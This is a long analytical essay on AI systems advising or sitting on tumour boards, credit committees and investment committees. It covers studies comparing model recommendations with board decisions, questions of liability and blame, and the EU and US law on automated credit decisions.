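| No advice | 5.4 |
| Advised to be generous | 6.1 |

Whether a person or an AI had written the advice made no significant difference to the punishment. But participants held selfish people more responsible for following an AI than for following a human adviser. People who gave to the charity despite selfish advice received slightly more punishment than those who gave without any advice. Participants therefore seem to punish people slightly for ignoring advice, even when the advice is bad.

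Mock jurors have blamed doctors more often when the doctors disagreed with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI software, reports in its blog post *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that when the abnormality was a brain bleed, 73% found the radiologist liable if an AI had spotted it and 50% if the AI had missed it too. When jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share finding the radiologist liable for missing a bleed the AI had spotted fell from 73% to 49%.

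*Medical malpractice and AI*, published by Radiology Business, describes a follow-up in which 75% of jurors blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had looked twice. This suggests that evidence of careful checking may protect a committee member who overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong. A record of how often the AI raises false alarms may also help protect that member.

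But agreeing with the AI isn't always safer. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports that people judged doctors both by whether they followed the AI and by whether the treatment was standard. In the study's scenario, a dose of chemotherapy harmed a cancer patient. Doctors who received standard advice were safer accepting it, but those who received unusual advice were not necessarily safer rejecting it. Each doctor decided alone, so it is unclear how jurors would divide blame among the members of a tumour board.

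### Whether voting against is enough

A member who doubts the AI might vote no. Under Braham and van Hees's test, a no vote in a yes-or-no decision doesn't count as a cause of the approval, but this doesn't excuse anything else the member did. A lender who votes against the furniture loan without mentioning the head of production lets the others decide on a file the lender knows is incomplete. The silence may contribute to the approval, and speaking up is a reasonable alternative.

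The test is also lenient towards members who vote no for show, expecting the loan to pass, because it depends on what they did rather than why. Most people would probably think less of them than of a colleague who voted no and tried to persuade the others.

With three options, even a sincere vote against the loan may not free a member from blame. Suppose the chair and the lender want to lend the full €2 million, the analyst and the AI prefer €1 million, and the risk manager votes to lend nothing. The chair breaks the tie in favour of the full loan. If the risk manager had voted for €1 million, that option would have won 3–2. By Braham and van Hees's reasoning, the risk manager is partly responsible for the full loan, despite liking it least. They also hold people in Florida who voted for Ralph Nader in the 2000 presidential election partly responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because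 voting for Al Gore would have made it less likely.

This verdict seems harsh, and Braham and van Hees acknowledge that it separates what people are responsible for from what they value. The verdict is more reasonable if the risk manager knew how the others would vote. Ignorance is a weaker excuse when an AI member announces its recommendation before the vote.

### What members still owe afterwards

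Members can owe something even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck and drive on. Kiener argues that the child's parents can demand that the driver acknowledge what happened, explain it and assure them that he took proper care. Sometimes he also owes them an apology.

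Members who approved a harmful decision on an AI's advice are in a similar position. Kiener's duty is to give one's own reasons, so "The AI recommended it" is not enough. Members should be able to say what they checked, why they trusted the recommendation and what they thought the decision would achieve. A member who objected and voted no has less to answer for, since they did not cause the harm in the same way. Storrs-Fox discusses how Britain's prime minister apologised for the state after the inquiry into contaminated blood. The chair can apologise for the committee in much the same way, but that doesn't explain the other members' reasoning.

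Susienka argues that some decisions, even correct ones, require a person to "bear the moral weight". If a board recommends ending a patient's treatment, someone should understand what this means for that patient's life and endorse the decision as their own. In Susienka's view, a doctor who merely passes on an AI's conclusion fails to respect the patient as a person, even if every expert would agree with the conclusion.

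One objection to Susienka's view is that patients may care more about getting the right treatment than about who chose it. If leaving the decision to an AI would save more lives, following her view could mean more deaths. She limits it to some high-stakes cases and wants the public to decide which ones. Her view is more convincing for a decision to end a patient's treatment than for a decision about a loan to buy cutting machines. Under her view, an AI may still advise, provided that a person really makes the decision. Susienka doubts that a person's signature is enough, because people who could override an AI are often under pressure to accept its output.

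A committee of people can fail in the same way if each member leaves the responsibility to the others. An AI's vote can make it harder to find a person to take responsibility. On the board with the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the AI, the surgeon would normally tell the patient that there will be no operation. But the surgeon voted to operate, so the anaesthetist is the only person who can honestly endorse the refusal.

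## Tumour boards

A tumour board rarely counts votes as the surgeon, the anaesthetist and the AI did. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* (Dogan, Bartin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more typical procedure at a hospital in Van, Turkey. The patient's doctor sends the file to every member a week before the meeting. At the meeting, the radiologists review the scans again on a projector, and the specialists discuss the case and settle on a recommendation by consensus. The treating doctor then has to discuss the recommendation with the patient and can still depart from it.

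Tumour boards change many treatment plans. *Evaluating Treatment Plan Modifications from Surgeons' Initial Recommendations* compares surgeons' plans for 216 patients with a board's later recommendations. The board added something to the plan in 38% of cases and replaced it entirely in another 25%.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Some specialists may miss tumour board meetings. A medical oncologist attended all of 97 meetings in Ankara, but a radiologist attended only 42% of them, according to *Assessing the accuracy of the GPT-4 model*.

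Members who do attend get little time. In *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2023) filmed 30 meetings of three English boards, which spent about three minutes on each patient. In the 24 discussions they analysed closely, surgeons did 47% of the talking on average. On the breast cancer board, five specialist nurses together did 4% of the talking and two oncologists did 28%. On the colorectal board, five nurses did 15% and two oncologists did only 1%, possibly because the board's oncologist had to dial in from another hospital. Interruptions, laughter and unfinished sentences were 45% more frequent in the second half of meetings, which Soukup and colleagues link to tiredness.

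Members who stay silent may well have something to say. In Sweden, hospitals expect nurses to tell the board the patient's views, as Rosell, Melander and colleagues (2022) note in *Registered nurses’ views on consideration of patient perspectives during multidisciplinary team meetings*. But *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer* reports that only surgeons and oncologists opened and closed cases on the English breast board, so a nurse had to find a chance to speak in between. Doctors hold back too. In a survey of board members that the Australian oncologists Sidhom and Poulsen published in 2008, most doctors said they had at some time disagreed with a board's decision in an important way, and most of those who had disagreed had not formally objected.

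An AI member can read the whole file, including the report of an absent radiologist, but it will compete with the nurse for the same three minutes of discussion.

### Seventeen patients in Mainz

Buhr and colleagues showed AI recommendations to a working board for head and neck cancer, with 8 to 12 members present for each case. Seventeen patients took part. Before the meeting, the researchers gave each patient's diagnosis, scan and pathology reports, earlier treatment and question for the board to two LLMs, Google's gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Both are small enough to run on an office laptop, which kept the data inside the hospital. The researchers instructed the models to follow German treatment guidelines but didn't provide the guidelines, so the models had to rely on their training.

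The ethics committee of the state medical association required the board to discuss each patient as usual and agree on a recommendation before seeing what the models had recommended. The board could then change its recommendation only if a model had raised a point that the board had overlooked or misjudged. Members did not know in advance which patients the models had assessed.

The board changed one recommendation, adding a follow-up examination after gemma-3-12b flagged an unchecked secondary finding on a CT scan. Buhr and colleagues think the board might otherwise have missed the finding.

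Members also rated the models' answers in anonymous questionnaires, usually about six per answer. They reported potentially hazardous information in 25 of 93 ratings of gemma-3-12b (27%) and 14 of 83 ratings of gpt-oss-20b (17%). These percentages are shares of ratings, not patients, and members sometimes disagreed widely about the same answer. Some of the errors were basic. The models mistook a procedure to collect tissue samples for an operation to remove the tumour, ignored earlier radiotherapy that was in the file, and used the nonexistent term "pulmocarcinoma". gpt-oss-20b brought up a PET-CT, a scan that can show where a cancer has spread, for 13 of the 17 patients. For five of them, it required the scan before recommending anything further.

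The models' answers were also long-winded. The board's recommendations had a median length of 20 words, while gemma-3-12b's had a median of 256, although it was told to use no more than 100. Reading one typical answer from each of the two models aloud at an ordinary pace would take almost two and a half minutes in total, nearly as long as the English boards spent on a patient.

Because the board heard the AI last, its members formed their first judgement independently of the models, which protected patients from advice the board might otherwise have adopted without thinking for itself. Members also didn't know which cases the models had assessed, so they couldn't rely on the AI to check a particular file. A permanent AI member would remove this second protection because it would assess every patient.

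The drawback is that the AI could not help while the board was still deciding. If members were torn between surgery and radiotherapy, they saw a good argument for one of them only after they had committed themselves, and people who have just agreed on a plan may not want to reopen it. Buhr and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they point out that the board did reopen one plan. The ethics committee's rule also excluded cases in which a model only made a better argument for an option the board had already considered. In 30% of ratings, members thought gemma-3-12b's answers could improve the decision, so one change in 17 may understate how useful the models could have been. It may also understate the harm they could have done to an undecided board.

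Seventeen patients are too few to say how often an AI would make such a catch. The 95% confidence interval for the share of changed recommendations runs from 0% to 29%. If an AI caught something important in one patient out of 20, there would be a 42% chance of no catches among 17 patients. At a rate of one patient out of five, there would still be a 12% chance of one catch or none. Buhr and colleagues calculate that about 240 patients would be enough to detect an improvement in the board's recommendations. Finding that many should be possible, since the three English boards reviewed 822 cases in 30 meetings.

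### Why agreement is a poor measure

Most researchers keep the AI out of the meeting and compare its recommendations with the board's. Agreement in these studies is commonly between 70% and 90%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025).

ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a comparison at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India. The board and ChatGPT, running on GPT-4 or GPT-5, separately assessed 106 patients with tumours at 21 different sites. They agreed fully on the main question in 54.7% of cases, partly in 33% and not at all in 12.3%. Agreement was highest on whether to aim for a cure and lowest on drug treatment and further tests.

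In the Hyderabad study, reviewers also compared the two recommendations in cases where the AI and the board partly agreed. They preferred the AI's recommendation for 21 patients (19.8% of all cases) and the board's for 14 (13.2%). This is mildly encouraging for the AI, but the sample is small. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven among 35 cases would occur by chance about three times in ten.

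A board can gain from an AI's recommendation only when the two differ, so it matters which side was better in those cases. An AI that always agreed with the board would have perfect concordance but add nothing. Suppose a board makes ten mistakes in 100 cases. One AI disagrees with it in 15 cases, including six of the ten mistakes. Another also disagrees in 15 cases, but the board was right in all of them. Both have a concordance of 85%, although the first could prevent up to six mistakes and the second could only cause them.

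Concordance also depends on how specific the question is. In Mainz, gemma-3-12b agreed with the board in 94% of cases on whether to aim for a cure or only to relieve symptoms, but it ranked the same treatment first in just 35%. The board was aiming for a cure in 15 of the 17 cases, so always answering "curative" would have scored 88%. gpt-oss-20b scored only 59% on the same question, but none of its answers contradicted the board. In the seven cases where it didn't match, its answers called for more tests and gave no clear recommendation.

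The surgeons' plans for those 216 patients support the same point. The board changed the aim of treatment for only five patients, so a surgeon working alone agreed with it about the aim in almost 98% of cases. Judged by that agreement alone, the board would seem hardly worth convening, but it added to or replaced 63% of the plans.

*Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* reports 95% agreement between the model and the board on 125 patients with pancreatic cancer, including all 22 whose cancer had already spread to other organs. But the stage of the disease largely determines the broad kind of treatment for such patients, so following a textbook would also have led to the board's choice.

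A high average rate of agreement with the board can also hide a serious weakness. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026) covers 300 patients in Ankara. At one setting, Google's medical model MedGemma matched the board in 70% of cases overall, but in only 11% of those where the board had chosen surgery or a similar procedure. Google's general model Gemini 2.5, which was given the treatment guidelines, matched the board in 85% of cases. Two senior board members rated 84% of its recommendations safe and the rest, about one in six, risky or harmful.

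Dogan and colleagues asked whether AI should be a member of cancer boards. Their totals for each type of treatment imply that ChatGPT matched the board in Van in 84 of 100 cases. They report a concordance of 76.4%, but that figure is their value of Cohen's kappa, 0.764, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

### Watson for Oncology

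Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that hospitals in several countries tried in the 2010s, is the best-known earlier attempt to give tumour boards AI advice. IBM trained it with specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It predates LLMs, so its failures are weak evidence of what current models can do, but researchers measured its success much as they measure that of current models.

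An Indian study by Somashekhar and colleagues compared Watson's recommendations for breast cancer patients with a tumour board's decisions. As Dogan and colleagues summarise it, Watson's recommendations matched 73% of the decisions the board made in 2014–2016. In 2016 the board did a blind second review of the cases where it had differed from Watson, and agreement rose to 93%.

Treatments had changed in the meantime, so some of the board's new answers were probably better than its old ones. But the board re-reviewed only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so agreement could not fall. If it had also re-reviewed the rest, it might have come to disagree with Watson on some of them.

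Somashekhar and colleagues later studied how often a board changes its decision after seeing the AI's advice. In results they presented in 2019, an Indian board did so in 13.6% of 1,000 cases, most often because Watson had pointed to newer evidence. This is far better evidence of influence than a concordance rate, and Mainz's one case in 17 is compatible with the Indian result. It is weaker evidence of benefit, because a board that defers to bad advice also changes its decisions. Independent judges or data on the patients' later health would be needed to tell whether the changes were improvements.

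In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from Watson, and that Watson had been trained with invented patients. IBM later gave up the product.

### What newer models can do

Models from the past two years contain far more medical knowledge than Watson did, and the best are much stronger than any that can run on an office laptop. *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking with a lung cancer board in Split, Croatia, on 100 consecutive patients. The model received the actual hospital records, which were sometimes incomplete or out of order. Two specialists from other hospitals graded the recommendations from 1 to 5 without being told where each came from. The model averaged 4.90 on the first 50 patients and 4.79 on the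 rest, while the board averaged 4.14 and 4.34.

The model's lead may be partly due to style. It wrote a full checklist for every patient, which tends to earn good marks, whereas a board writes down what the treating doctor needs. The graders also had very different standards, and before they discussed their marks, they had given the board the same grade in only 31% of cases. Still, they found just three of the model's 100 answers seriously inadequate, a far better result than the hazard ratings in Mainz.

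For the second 50 patients, the board knew that researchers would compare its decisions with an AI's. The board's average grade rose by 0.2, which was not a significant difference. Such a comparison may therefore do little to make a board more or less careful, though these members never saw the AI's answers during the meeting.

In October 2026 Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests to reach a diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

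The cases were simulated, and the physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would send such difficult cases to specialists. MAI-DxO also had to diagnose the patient. A tumour board usually has the diagnosis already and must decide what to do, often for someone who is frail or doesn't want the standard treatment. The results make it plausible that an AI member would know more medicine than anyone else on the board, but they are weaker evidence that it would choose better treatments than the whole board.

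They do change what is at stake in the Mainz arrangement. Withholding a model's advice until the end does little harm if the model confuses a biopsy with an operation. Withholding advice that is usually right could harm patients more, but the members would also be more tempted to defer to it.

A study now under way in Paris hospitals should give a fairer comparison. Tundra Space's copy of the study's registry entry, *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, describes a test of six leading LLMs, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 invented cases. Two boards judge every case independently, so the researchers can see how often the boards disagree before they count a model's disagreement against it. A panel that doesn't know who made each recommendation will judge the differences. The researchers also keep a separate count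 of recommendations that could do serious harm, because high agreement can hide them.

However, the Paris boards will not hear the models' advice. A trial in Guangzhou, China, gives doctors AI help with real patients' files, but Clinical Trials Finder's *Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT* describes 40 junior doctors writing reports individually. Neither study will show how a strong model affects the discussion when it takes part.

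### Who answers for a board's advice

A patient harmed by a board's recommendation usually can't sue the board, because it is not a legal person. The claim is against the hospital or individual doctors, depending on the country and on who employs the doctors. Sidhom and Poulsen examined the law in 2006 and concluded that members are individually accountable for decisions within their own expertise, even if they have never met the patient.

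In Britain, courts compare a doctor with competent practitioners of the same specialty. If a radiologist carelessly misreads a scan and the surgeon relies on the report, the radiologist has probably been negligent, but the surgeon probably hasn't, unless there was reason to doubt the report. An AI member cannot take over part of the work in this way, at least for now, because it has no professional duty that a court could hold it to. A radiologist who accepts the AI's reading of the file must be able to defend that reading as a radiologist. Dogan and colleagues conclude that as long as doctors bear the responsibility, AI should only make suggestions.

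The treating doctor bears more responsibility than the other members because the board's recommendation is only advice. If the patient has become too weak for a recommended operation since the scan, the treating doctor has to notice and call it off. The doctor must also get the patient's consent. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about the risks that matter to them and about reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), it held that doctors can use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion would support them.

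A doctor doesn't have to offer a treatment merely because an AI suggested it. But if the AI recommends radiotherapy, and the members choose surgery while agreeing that radiotherapy would also be reasonable, the patient should hear about both. A treating doctor who missed the meeting can explain the alternative only if the board recorded it, and a 20-word recommendation has little room for it.

A member who disagrees can ask the board to record the objection. The record is useful evidence of what the member knew and argued at the time, but it probably protects the member less than people hope. A surgeon who objects to an operation and then performs it is still answerable for performing it. The record may also count against the other members, because it proves that somebody warned them. An AI's recorded recommendation can count against them in the same way.

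The American mock jurors blamed a radiologist more often for missing something that an AI had flagged, but they were judging a single scan, in which the abnormality was either there or not. A claim against the members of a tumour board would be harder to prove, because the family would have to show that the board's choice caused the patient's death. A patient who died after surgery might also have died after the radiotherapy that the AI had recommended.

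Boards may still worry about such claims and order tests they consider unnecessary. If gpt-oss-20b were a permanent member in Mainz, the minutes would mention a PET-CT for about three patients in four, and each refusal would look bad if a hidden tumour turned up a year later. Approving every scan would be safer for the members, but patients would receive more radiation and some would wait longer for treatment.

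## Credit and investment committees

Members of a credit committee can protect themselves by refusing a loan, much as members of a tumour board can by ordering one more scan, because a refused loan cannot default. But the bank needs income from lending, so the committee has to approve some loans knowing that a few borrowers will not repay.

The margin for error is narrow. Suppose the bank would earn €40,000 a year (2%) after costs on the €2 million furniture loan, and would lose €900,000 (45%) if the firm defaulted. One default would then cancel a year's profit from more than 22 such loans. The loan is worth making only if the chance of default is below about 4.3% a year, so the committee has to distinguish a 2% risk from a 6% one.

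### Which loans reach the committee

Most loans never reach a committee. When somebody applies for a credit card or a small personal loan, a statistical model typically turns their income, debts and payment history into a score. The bank's software approves applications above one cut-off, refuses those below another, and passes the rest to a loan officer. Larger loans go to officers who can each approve up to a set limit, and the committee decides any loan above every officer's limit. It may also review smaller loans that break one of the bank's rules, and requests for more time from borrowers who have fallen behind.

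By the time a case reaches the committee, people have already removed many of the bad ones. A lender rarely spends weeks on a loan that the committee is sure to refuse, and the analyst may have asked for better terms before the meeting. So a committee that approves 95% of its cases isn't necessarily careless. It can also approve a smaller amount, ask for more collateral, or add a *covenant*, a promise such as keeping the firm's total debt below a set level. An AI that only recommends yes or no leaves out much of what the committee does.

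### How the memorandum frames the discussion

Members mostly know the borrower through the *credit memorandum*, in which the analyst describes the firm, forecasts its cash flow, lists the risks and recommends a decision. The analyst usually pairs each risk with a reason for tolerating it. Anyone who disagrees has to argue against a finished case, often within a few minutes.

The choice of scenarios shows how much this framing matters. Suppose the furniture maker sells €10 million of goods a year. Materials and other costs that vary with sales take 70% of that, fixed costs take €2.2 million, and loan payments would be €400,000. Banks divide the available cash by the payments due to get a *coverage ratio*, which has to stay above 1.

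| Scenario | Cash before loan payments | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sales as forecast | €800,000 | 2.0 |
| Sales fall by 10% | €500,000 | 1.25 |
| The customer who buys 40% leaves | −€400,000 | The firm cannot pay |

A memorandum with only the first two rows describes a firm that can survive a bad year. Its figures are correct, but it leaves out the scenario that would ruin the firm. The analyst knows about the big customer and could add the third row, but an AI drafting from the file could do so only if it learned how much that customer buys, either from the file or by asking the analyst.

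### Where AI enters

AI can enter this process at four points. The oldest is scoring, which banks did with statistical models long before LLMs. An LLM can also draft the memorandum, challenge the memorandum's case, or give a recorded opinion on each loan. Only challenging the case or giving an opinion makes the AI a member of the committee, though a system that drafts the memorandum determines which scenarios the members see.

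Having an LLM write the first draft also changes the analyst's job. An analyst who builds a forecast from the accounts has to ask why inventory rose while sales were flat, but one who corrects a fluent draft can miss that question because nothing in the text is wrong. But an LLM can also compare every figure in a long file and find an inconsistency that a tired analyst would overlook. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the bank uses the time it saves to check more or to make more loans.

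If a bank buys one model to do all four jobs, the four documents may share errors, and members may mistake their agreement for confirmation. A misread debt figure would pass from the score to the memorandum and then to the opinion. The challenge might miss it too, since the same model would be reading the same page.

Public evidence on AI members of credit committees is scarce, and most of it comes from vendors. A vendor can show that its software drafts a memorandum in minutes, but that doesn't establish whether the loans are better or whether the risk manager still objects. Credit files are confidential, and a bank has little reason to publish the loans on which its committee and its AI disagreed. The most detailed public account of an AI on a working committee in finance comes from an investor.

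### MAIA and Mubadala's investment committee

An investment committee hears a deal team's case, then decides whether to buy a company or a stake in one, and at what price. An investor may multiply its money, while a lender can earn no more than the interest and fees. This makes refusing less safe for an investor, since the profit missed on one excellent deal can exceed the losses on several poor ones.

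Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state investor, announced in December 2024 that an AI would join its committee. Kamel reported that the chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, had set a deadline of 1 January 2025. The AI would be "not in decision-making for the time being, but a consultative co-pilot", helping with due diligence and offering a perspective on every decision. According to The Circuit's *Mubadala’s Khaldoon Al Mubarak touts fund’s ‘AI copilot’ at conference in Pittsburgh*, by July 2025 Al Mubarak was describing the AI as part of the committee, and it also interacted with the teams pitching investments.

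Waleed Al Muhairi, Mubadala's deputy chief executive and a member of the committee, gave the fullest description in a Bloomberg interview at Davos in January 2026. He said Mubadala had created "an AI investment committee member" over the previous nine months. That would date it to about April 2025, after the deadline, unless he was leaving out an earlier version. It started at the level of a junior associate, summarising investment memos and checking whether valuations were reasonable. Members now talk to it aloud and tell it to argue against the deal team, though Al Muhairi said it was "not incredible yet".

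Reports disagree about the role of MAIA, short for Mubadala AI & Analytics. Chourasia (2026), in *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty*, writes that MAIA became a member of the committee in early 2026, but gives no source. Index.vn, summarising a *Financial Times* article, describes Maia as an internal AI that supports the committee. Al Mubarak's description is closer to the second account. He called MAIA a "proprietary, AI-enabled platform" for investment intelligence and efficiency in a conversation with Michael Milken at a Milken Institute summit in late 2025, reported in Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Accelerates AI Strategy with Major Economic Ramifications*. The same article describes the AI member separately, still as a consultative co-pilot.

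MAIA is most likely the wider platform, and the "AI member" an assistant running on it or beside it. Either way, the assistant advises the committee but does not vote. Mubadala's published list of committee members, which Universal Asset Owners' *Mubadala Investment Company* reproduced in September 2026, contains twelve people and no AI. The twelve answer to Mubadala's board for the company's investment strategy and performance. The phrase "for the time being" left room for the AI to get a vote later, but none of these accounts mentions that happening. They also don't mention any deal that the committee rejected or changed because of the AI, or any case in which the committee overrode the AI's advice.

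Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s Mubadala says needs more compute to power AI push* (2025) goes further, describing a fund that increasingly relies on AI to screen deals and make investment decisions. A fund can do this and still give an AI committee member only an advisory seat. The committee never discusses a deal that an AI screens out, so the screening system may have more power over that deal than the AI member has over the deals that get through.

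Al Mubarak also said that Mubadala had made "digital twins" of the committee's members, which mimic their thinking and the questions they would ask. A deal team could use these to prepare, and might notice a missing figure a week before the meeting. But it could also learn which weaknesses nobody will ask about. A twin's view that reaches the committee should not count as a second opinion alongside that of the member it copies, because the two are likely to share blind spots.

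Mubadala was also building a "contrarian AI agent". Like any devil's advocate, it should be judged by the flaws it finds. There is no public record of whether it has found any at Mubadala, and Al Muhairi's remarks are an executive's impression of a tool his own company built. *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala develops AI 'Super Brain' to boost decision making* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the fund, as it extends its AI, plans to introduce a platform in 2027 that brings together more than 600,000 deal documents.

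Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, may give AI a vote. Financial News' *Meet the newest member of private equity's investment committee* reports that senior consultants predict this. The consultants' firms may be paid to help bring it about, and the prediction includes no example of a committee on which an AI already votes.

A survey that Mubadala published with the consultancy Bain and the technology investor MGX gives a less optimistic picture of the industry in early 2025. As the World Economic Forum's *How AI can redefine investment strategy and generate value for financial firms* (2025) summarises it, the survey covered 30 private equity firms with $3.2 trillion under management. Only 2% expected significant value from AI that year, while 93% expected moderate to substantial benefits within three to five years. (Two per cent of 30 firms is less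 than one firm, so the figure must be a share of something else, perhaps individual partners.) Firms were mostly using AI to make their staff more efficient. Even the optimistic respondents were predicting benefits in general, not that an AI would vote.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Calling an AI an adviser does not settle who has legally made the decision. The leading case in the European Union concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. A bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the data, which it called a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

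Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes such a decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that people would lose protection if only the lender's final step counted, because the lender might not know how the score was produced and the agency would not have to explain it.

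A credit committee differs from that lender because several people discuss each case, but the Court looked at what the score did in practice, and discussion may change little. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted before the judgment similarly require a person's involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Five people who spend two minutes confirming a recommendation might not meet this standard, even if each has a vote.

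How often the committee follows its AI is a poor test, because the direction of its overrides matters. Suppose the AI recommends approving 170 applications from individuals and refusing 30, and the committee follows it in 194 of the 200 cases, or 97%. If all six overrides were approvals, the committee approved one in five of the applicants the AI recommended refusing, so a negative recommendation was not close to final. If all six were refusals, the committee refused everyone the AI recommended refusing. In the second scenario, the committee looks much more like the lender in the SCHUFA case, although it followed the AI equally often in both.

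Even 30 refusals out of 30 would not prove that the committee drew strongly on the AI, because the members might have refused the same applicants on their own. The bank could show this if the members had recorded their views before seeing the recommendation. Minutes that record only the final vote don't show whether members agreed with the AI or deferred to it. The AI's official role matters less than its influence on the outcome. An AI with a vote may decide nothing if the people regularly outvote it, while an AI that only observes may be making the decision in the Court's sense if its doubts always lead to refusal. However, the Court was not ruling on a committee, and a judge might give more weight to a real discussion than this comparison does.

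If Article 22 applies, the bank may still use the system when this is necessary for the contract, the law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. The bank must then have safeguards, which normally include the applicant's right to have a person intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision. The applicant can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract, the Court of Justice held that the explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how, and that a complex formula is not enough.

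These rules protect individuals, so the furniture maker could not rely on Article 22 if it is a limited company, though a carpenter trading under their own name could. The right is therefore stronger for the small personal loans that banks automate than for the large company loans that committees usually decide. For many consumer loans, the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. The EU AI Act also requires human oversight of systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness.

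### Reasons for a refusal

Under American law, the reasons for a refusal matter more than whether a machine made it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses a consumer credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. "The AI recommended refusal" would also be inadequate because, like those statements, it doesn't tell the applicant what to correct.

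Companies have this right too. If the furniture maker had revenues above $1 million and had applied to an American bank, it could get written reasons for the refusal by asking within 60 days of hearing about it. European data protection law would give the company no such right.

The reasons given for a refusal must also be the real ones, which is harder to ensure with a committee than with a scorecard. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, if a score leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If a person judges the application, the reasons must come from the factors that person actually reviewed. If the score leaves the case undecided and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from both.

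Suppose the committee refuses the furniture loan by three votes to two. The analyst voted against it because one customer buys 40% of the output, the risk manager because the bank has lent too much to furniture makers, and the AI because profits had fallen for two years, so no single reason has a majority. The bank could list all three, since each contributed to the refusal, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. But it could not describe the risk manager's reason only as "internal policy". The firm can try to reduce its dependence on one customer, but if the problem is the bank's other loans, it can only apply elsewhere.

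An LLM can always write a specific, plausible reason for recommending refusal, but that reason need not match what produced the recommendation. If the AI cites a fall in profits, removing that fall from the file and running the case again would be a better test. If the AI still recommends refusal, the bank has grounds to doubt that the fall was a principal reason. Human lenders can also misreport their motives, but colleagues can question them and the bank can discipline them for lying.

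The duty to give reasons for a refusal falls on the lender, so a bank cannot meet it by referring the applicant to its software vendor. A refusal can be unlawful even when the notice is well written, because Regulation B also forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex. An accurate reason might reveal such discrimination.

### American guidance on models

Bank supervisors are concerned more with the bank's own losses than with the applicant. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* now covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, including statistical credit scoring. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and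 rapidly evolving", but the guidance still covers other kinds of AI.

Oddly, when an LLM holds the fifth seat on a committee, the guidance covers the score in the file but not the system that interprets the score and argues about it with the members. The same footnote leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for such systems through its own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including these systems. It also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

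The guidance is not binding even where it applies. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices. A bank that lost large sums after letting an untested LLM sway its credit committee could not safely rely on the footnote as a defence.

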